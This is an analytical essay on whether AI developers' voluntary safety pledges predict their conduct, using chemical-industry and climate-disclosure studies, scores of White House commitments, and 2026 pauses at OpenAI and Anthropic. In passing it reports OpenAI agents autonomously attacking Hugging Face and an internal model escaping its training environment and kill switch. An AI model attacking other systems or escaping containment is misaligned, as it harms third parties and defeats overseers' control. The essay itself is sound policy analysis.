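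Penalties are the better measure here because the company does not write them, although they cover only the offenses that regulators find. Leaving Russia was also a real act, but it was a single decision in unusual circumstances, and the difference was slight. Signing may have indicated how companies respond to a public outcry, but it did not indicate that they obeyed labor and environmental law, which is closer to what the statement's readers would have expected.

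### Climate disclosures and targets

Climate commitments vary more in wording than signatures on a shared text do, so they can be used to test whether precision matters. In *How Cheap Talk in Climate Disclosures Relates to Climate Initiatives, Corporate Emissions, and Reputation Risk*, Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024) used a language model to classify the climate commitments in 14,584 annual reports, published between 2010 and 2020, as specific or vague. They call the share of vague commitments "cheap talk." Economists use the term more broadly, since a precise promise can be just as unenforceable. Companies with a larger share of vague commitments had faster-growing emissions and more negative news coverage.

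This is a correlation, and vague wording probably did not cause the emissions. A company that plans to expand may avoid promising a figure it expects to miss. If so, outsiders can infer something about the company's plans from its wording. The correlation also suggests that some companies would rather be vague than make a precise promise they expect to break, even when nobody can enforce it.

Even when a target is precise, a company may never report whether it met it. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, traced 1,041 companies with emissions targets that ended in 2020. Of these, 633 (61%) met their targets, 88 missed them, and 320 stopped mentioning them. If the 320 had all missed their targets too, the failure rate would be 39%, not the 8% that companies reported.

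Even the 61% is hard to interpret, because the companies chose their own targets and the pandemic reduced travel and production in the year the targets ended. Some would have reached the same emissions without promising anything.

The press reported on only three of the 88 failures. Jiang and colleagues also found no significant stock market reaction and no change in environmental ratings. Yet the companies' press coverage and ratings had improved when they announced the targets. Suppose a company gains 2 in goodwill from announcing a target that it is certain to miss, and pays a penalty only if the press notices. With a 3 in 88 chance of that, the penalty would have to exceed 58 to deter the announcement. The argument that public commitments constrain a company depends on somebody checking whether it met them, and in this case hardly anybody did.

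### How far the comparison with AI holds

The chemical industry is a better guide to AI than eBay is, because AI developers write their own terms, as the chemical companies did, and most of the harm from a broken promise would fall on other people. An eBay seller who sends the wrong signal loses her own money, but a factory that ignores its code mainly harms its neighbors, so it can gain from a reputation for being careful without wanting to be careful. The chemical industry's example therefore gives outsiders less reason for trust than eBay's does.

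Developers also share a reputation. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. A careful developer has good reason to want a common pledge, because a rival's accident could lead to its own regulation. But the rival has good reason to sign the pledge and do nothing, and outsiders would then see the same promise from both.

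Outside ratings could make this worse if they scored developers by how many safety documents they published, because a company could then improve its score by writing more of them. ESG ratings seem to allow this. Scores based on incidents or outside tests would be harder to improve that way.

The small number of AI developers limits what we can learn from averages. If six developers signed a pledge and six did not, and they broke the law at the same rates as the companies in the Roundtable study, we would expect about four offenders among the signatories and two or three among the rest, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. But a small group is easier to watch. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear companies inspect one another, and which the scholar Joseph Rees judged highly successful at reducing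 the risk of accidents. The institute had fewer members, regulation limited competition between them, and a government regulator backed it. It twice gave the regulator its assessment of a member, and one of those cases ended in a shutdown order. AI also has few developers, but they compete fiercely.

Researchers could judge chemical companies by their emissions because factories release and report them every year. King and Lenox did not measure performance by accidents, which are too rare to reveal much about a firm. Outsiders fear rare accidents most with AI, so years without one would be weak evidence that developers were keeping their promises. High average compliance is also less reassuring when a single failure could be disastrous. If each of 12 developers had an independent 95% chance of keeping a vital promise, the chance that at least one broke it would still be 46%.

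AI also changes faster than chemical plants do. A factory's emissions last year are a good guide to this year's, but how a developer handled an earlier model may be a poor guide to how it will handle a far more capable one. The first safety framework dates from 2023, so most developers have had little time to build the kind of record that made self-policing promises informative. Their record since then is short and uneven, but it is more directly relevant to their next promise than the chemical industry's record is.

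## What AI developers did after they had pledged

AI developers made their first major promises to a government in 2023, when the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from them. Seven companies signed in July and eight more in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, and protect their unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need to run it. The White House created no way to monitor compliance.

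### Promises to the White House

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator and agreed 76% of the time. The whole team settled the remaining cases.

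The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), while Apple scored 13%. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. Six of the seven early signers also belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes guidance on carrying out such commitments, and the seventh, Inflection, scored 37%. The early signers' higher average may therefore reflect their membership in the Forum rather than greater sincerity.

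Scores varied even more between commitments. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated audio and images so that people can identify them, 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and 17% on protecting model weights. (The paper later gives the last figure as 23%, but only 17% fits its scores for individual companies.) The 92% average is inflated because half of the companies made no audio or image models and passed automatically. The other half averaged 84%.

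If companies keep promises mainly when it also benefits them, the scores should be highest where a company has its own reasons to act. The table shows some of the indicators, and its last column gives plausible motives, which the researchers did not score.

| What the companies promised | Companies with public evidence of it | What a company gains |
|---|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 of 16 | Advertising |
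| Set up or join a forum for sharing information | 16 of 16 | Goodwill at little cost, since joining one government consortium was enough |
| Report what their models should not be used for | 15 of 16 | Some protection from blame when customers misuse them |
| Share information with government | 2 of 16 | Little, and it invites scrutiny |
| Test for all the kinds of risk named | 2 of 16 | Little, and it may turn up problems |
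| Run a program to detect insider threats | 1 of 16 | Protection from theft, but little from publicizing it |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 of 16 | Little |

Most of these results fit the prediction. Wang and colleagues attribute the perfect score for reporting capabilities to market forces. Image marking also fits, because six of the eight companies that needed to do it sat on the steering committee of the coalition behind the main industry standard and had therefore promised something they were taking part in anyway.

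The scores are better evidence that self-interest shapes what companies publish than that it shapes what they do. On security, for example, 11 companies scored zero, even though a developer's weights are some of its most valuable property and it has good reason to guard them whether or not it promised to. The most likely explanation is that these companies said nothing about their security, since a company gains nothing by describing its defenses to potential thieves. A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence, and the companies had promised to publish information under just one of the eight commitments.

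It is harder to explain why eight companies showed no evidence of offering rewards for reporting flaws. A company that offers such rewards has good reason to advertise them, because more people will then look for flaws. Perhaps these companies did not want outsiders to find embarrassing problems. But if so, their interests were less obvious than they seemed, and almost any score could be made to fit the prediction afterwards.

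The study also has no comparison group, so it cannot show what the promises changed. Suppose 95% of companies that promise to report their models' capabilities do so, but 90% would have done so without promising. Then only about one in 19 of the companies that kept the promise did so because of it. Now suppose 40% of companies that promised an insider-threat program had one, and 10% would have had one without promising. Three in four of those programs would exist because of the promise. One promise can therefore have more effect than another even if fewer companies keep it. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they have done about a commitment, perhaps six months after making it, partly so that outsiders can tell whether anything changed.

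### Promises that companies withdrew

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported on July 7 that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments. The finding came from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

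In *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026), Sabina Nong, who led the evidence gathering, explained the main changes. Anthropic had promised to pause regardless of what its rivals did, but now would consider pausing only if they paused too. OpenAI had attached similar conditions. Google DeepMind and Meta, which had also promised to pause unilaterally, had "voided those commitments entirely."

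Both promises were still in the frameworks that METR compared in December 2025. An outsider who relied on those texts would have predicted that both companies would stop if a model became too dangerous, while one who considered only commercial incentives would have predicted that they would keep such promises as long as doing so didn't hurt their business. The withdrawals fit the second prediction better. Neither company can now break the promise it withdrew, so a later count of broken promises would make both look better than they should.

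Nong's summary simplifies the changes at Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's promise to delay when well ahead does not depend on rivals doing the same, and OpenAI's exception concerns lowering safeguards rather than pausing. If she simplified the other two companies' changes as much, parts of their promises may survive. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, also wants binding standards for the whole industry, and a record of broken voluntary promises supports his case. But anyone can compare two versions of a published framework, so this finding depends less on the reviewers' opinions than the grades do.

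Outsiders can learn little about companies' promises from the rankings. Axios reports that Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the same edition that found it had dropped its promise to pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, only four of the 37 indicators concern safety frameworks, while ten concern information sharing, so a company that promises less can still raise its score by publishing more.

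The same review reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models. Between 2024 and 2026, as defense work became available, all four dropped the bans and formed defense partnerships. Anyone who had based their predictions on the companies' financial incentives rather than on the bans would have been right in all four cases.

Anthropic was a partial exception. Krishan reports that in February 2026 it refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its models and lost the contract. It was defending two narrower restrictions it had kept, on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The refusal is much better evidence that Anthropic meant these restrictions than their text alone, because a company that did not mean them could easily have copied the text but would have had little reason to give up the contract. Outsiders could also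 see the demand, the refusal and the loss. But this should make them more confident only in restrictions of that kind. Amodei has said that using Anthropic's models to choose targets would not cross its red lines as long as a human makes the final decision.

### Anthropic gives up its promise to stop

In the same month, Anthropic withdrew its unconditional promise to stop, which might have been far more burdensome, and replaced it with commitments that depend on what its competitors do. Anthropic explained in the revised policy, quoted by Axios, that pausing alone could result in "a world that is less safe."

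The argument is reasonable, but it would have been just as reasonable when Anthropic made the promise, since it had rivals then too. By the time of the revision, the company was more likely to have to keep the promise. Two weeks earlier, it had said it was finding it harder to rule out that its newest model had crossed one of its thresholds. It could also have left the promise in place and relied on the old policy's exception for rivals that made no similar commitments when necessary.

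Anthropic's original promise to hold back more or less disappeared as models approached the point where it applied. Someone who looked only at the company's commercial incentives would have expected this, while someone who took the promise literally would have expected Anthropic to keep it. But a company that cared only about money would have found it more attractive to keep the promise, enjoy the goodwill, and declare its safeguards adequate whenever it wanted to proceed, because outsiders could rarely have shown otherwise.

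The withdrawal is therefore some evidence that Anthropic will show less restraint than it promised, but also that it is candid. Suppose that, among companies that no longer intend to keep a promise, 80% of candid ones would withdraw it and 30% of the others would. An outsider who had thought such a company as likely to be candid as not should raise that probability to 73% after the withdrawal. She should also expect the company to press ahead in a close race, because it has said it might.

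Amodei has since made a looser promise. In his November essay, he writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop." This promise sounds stronger than the current policy because it has no exception for careless rivals, but it depends entirely on what Anthropic's leaders believe. Nobody else can observe that, and people who have staked a company on a belief rarely find it easy to give up. A careless developer could make the same promise without fear of being caught breaking it.

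### OpenAI pauses some of its training

OpenAI's framework faced a more direct test that summer, when the company began to suspect that Astra had reached Critical.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July, just after its agents attacked Hugging Face | Paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet |
| August 7 | Announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements |
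| August 18 | Announced that it had paused some training for two weeks and that its largest planned run was still on hold |
| September 1 | Formally rated Astra Critical |
| September 3 | Released Astra |

During the two-week pause, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. This is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. In its August 18 statement, OpenAI cited the Hugging Face attack and the preliminary evidence about Astra as its reasons. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) emphasized the attack. OpenAI did not formally give a Critical rating until two weeks after the announcement, so the pause was not simply a response to that rating.

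A reader who trusted the framework's requirement for safeguards during development would have predicted tighter security around Astra. OpenAI went further than a literal reading required, in ways she might not have predicted. It acted while it was still unsure of the rating, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the pause extended to future models. Some training and testing of Astra continued under the new controls, however, so OpenAI did less than a reader who remembered only the word "halt" might have expected.

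OpenAI had commercial reasons both to hurry and to pause. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes investors disappointed with OpenAI's growth. OpenAI's revenue had risen 18% to $6.7 billion in the second quarter, while Anthropic's exceeded $11.5 billion, and OpenAI's operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. But its agents had just broken into another company's systems, and a second attack could have brought lawsuits, new laws and lost customers. Even a developer that cared only about money might have paused to repair its defenses.

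This makes the pause weaker evidence that OpenAI is careful. Suppose that after such an attack, 90% of careful developers and 60% of careless ones would pause some training. An outsider who had put the chance that OpenAI is careful at 50% should raise it to only 60% after seeing the pause.

The pause cost OpenAI something whether or not anyone believed its explanation, so it was not cheap talk. OpenAI says that the new security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research." It estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use, which adds about $20 million for every $100 million of monitored computing. Those costs will last longer than two weeks, and a company that wanted only good publicity could have avoided them.

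The commercial delay is harder to measure. Liu reports that Altman still expected to release new models soon and said the pause would affect later ones. Astra came out 27 days after OpenAI's first warning about it. Outsiders do not know when it would have appeared otherwise, or when the largest run would have begun. Liu also reports that some online commenters suspected developers would start citing safety whenever a training run was going badly, and from outside, such a pause would look like one made for safety.

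OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to continue. An internal group of company leaders advises on safeguards, but the framework allows OpenAI's top leadership to reject its advice, subject to oversight by a board committee. The company's confidence proved at least partly misplaced. In September it paused training of its most powerful models again, after an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026). The second pause shows that OpenAI was willing to stop more than once, but also that a promise to continue only with adequate safeguards is only as reliable as the judgment of whoever decides what is adequate.

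### Anthropic delays its next model

Anthropic's delay in November is more surprising, because nobody had publicly forced it. The company postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of security and alignment than it had then reached. He says that no safety or security incident prompted the decision.

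The company also paused general releases of new advanced models. According to Nolan, it had moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security work before it began moving the further 100 or more.

None of Anthropic's published promises clearly required this. Amodei presented the company's actions as first steps towards following the legislation he proposes, and did not tie them to its promise to delay when in the lead. His September essay had not committed the company to slowing down alone. A careful reader of the company's statements would therefore have predicted no delay, and so would most people who knew only that the company was in an expensive race and had just sold shares to the public.

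Amodei calls a delay of six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, it would lose nearly half its lead. OpenAI's two-week delay, which came just after a serious incident, would use up about 15% of such a lead. If 40% of careful developers would delay for six weeks without an incident, and only 5% of careless ones would, an outsider who was 50% confident that Anthropic is careful should become 89% confident after seeing it delay.

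That figure is too high if Anthropic had other reasons to delay. One purpose of the delay was to protect the model's weights, which even a company indifferent to the public would want to do. Anthropic was also under pressure from people whose opinion it values. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company, that a coalition had declared it not a safe AI lab, and that more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. A developer that depends on recruits who care about safety might have slowed down just to keep them. If such pressures would lead 20% of careless developers to delay, the outsider's confidence should rise only to 67%. The jump in the share price suggests that the delay may also have cost investors less than it appears.

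Anthropic announced the delay 11 days after its shares began trading, when it had already raised its money. It could also have recovered some of the cost by using the computers reserved for the training run for something else, such as serving customers. Only Anthropic had seen the schedule from which the six weeks are measured, so a company whose data center would not have been ready until January could have announced the same delay and lost nothing.

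Amodei's explanation is itself only a statement, but lying would carry some risk. Anthropic is now a listed company, so investors might sue if he had concealed an incident that later cost them money. METR evaluators working inside the company may also be able to find out whether the run was really due to begin in November. Outsiders will have more reason to believe the explanation if METR confirms it.

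Even people who wanted Anthropic to slow down disagree about how much credit it deserves. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges that the company sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes does not, and sometimes is forced to act by circumstances. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) calls the essay a step in the right direction. But Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and an international agreement, while Amodei considers stopping AI development neither feasible nor desirable. Outsiders cannot infer from a six-week delay whether Anthropic would accept a six-month one.

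Anthropic slowed down, at least briefly, after it replaced its promise to stop in February. The delay shows that outsiders would have been wrong to infer from the replacement that the company would never slow down unless its rivals did. In this case, neither the promise nor its withdrawal was a good guide to the company's conduct.

### What has not been tested

These episodes involve only a handful of companies and are not independent. The Hugging Face attack alarmed the whole industry, and each developer was watching the others. Suppose four independent events were each 1.2 times as likely if pledges influence developers as if only commercial incentives do. Someone who began 50% confident that pledges matter would end up 67% confident. The real events justify a smaller adjustment, because they share causes and some of them are evidence against it.

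Outsiders also see a selective record, because a developer that pauses usually wants people to know, while one that considers pausing and decides against it has no reason to say so. If a company faced ten such decisions, paused twice and announced both pauses, its public record would show the two pauses and none of the eight decisions against pausing. Evaluators with access to internal discussions could count those eight, but the public would learn the number only if the company let the evaluators publish it.

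Developers have shown that they will pause for weeks after an accident or under pressure from critics. None has yet publicly faced the most important test, which is whether it would hold back a valuable model for a year while a less careful rival took its customers. Anthropic's current policy does not promise that the company would do so. Google DeepMind and Meta withdrew their promises, so outsiders can no longer see whether those two would have kept them in that situation.

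The next scheduled test is in January 2027, when Anthropic must decide whether its security and alignment are good enough to begin pretraining. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company would postpone the run again if necessary. If it starts on time, outsiders will learn little, because it may have either met its standard or lost patience. If a rival releases a stronger model first and Anthropic still waits, outsiders would have better reason to believe its other promises about delay, because commercial incentives alone would not have predicted the wait.
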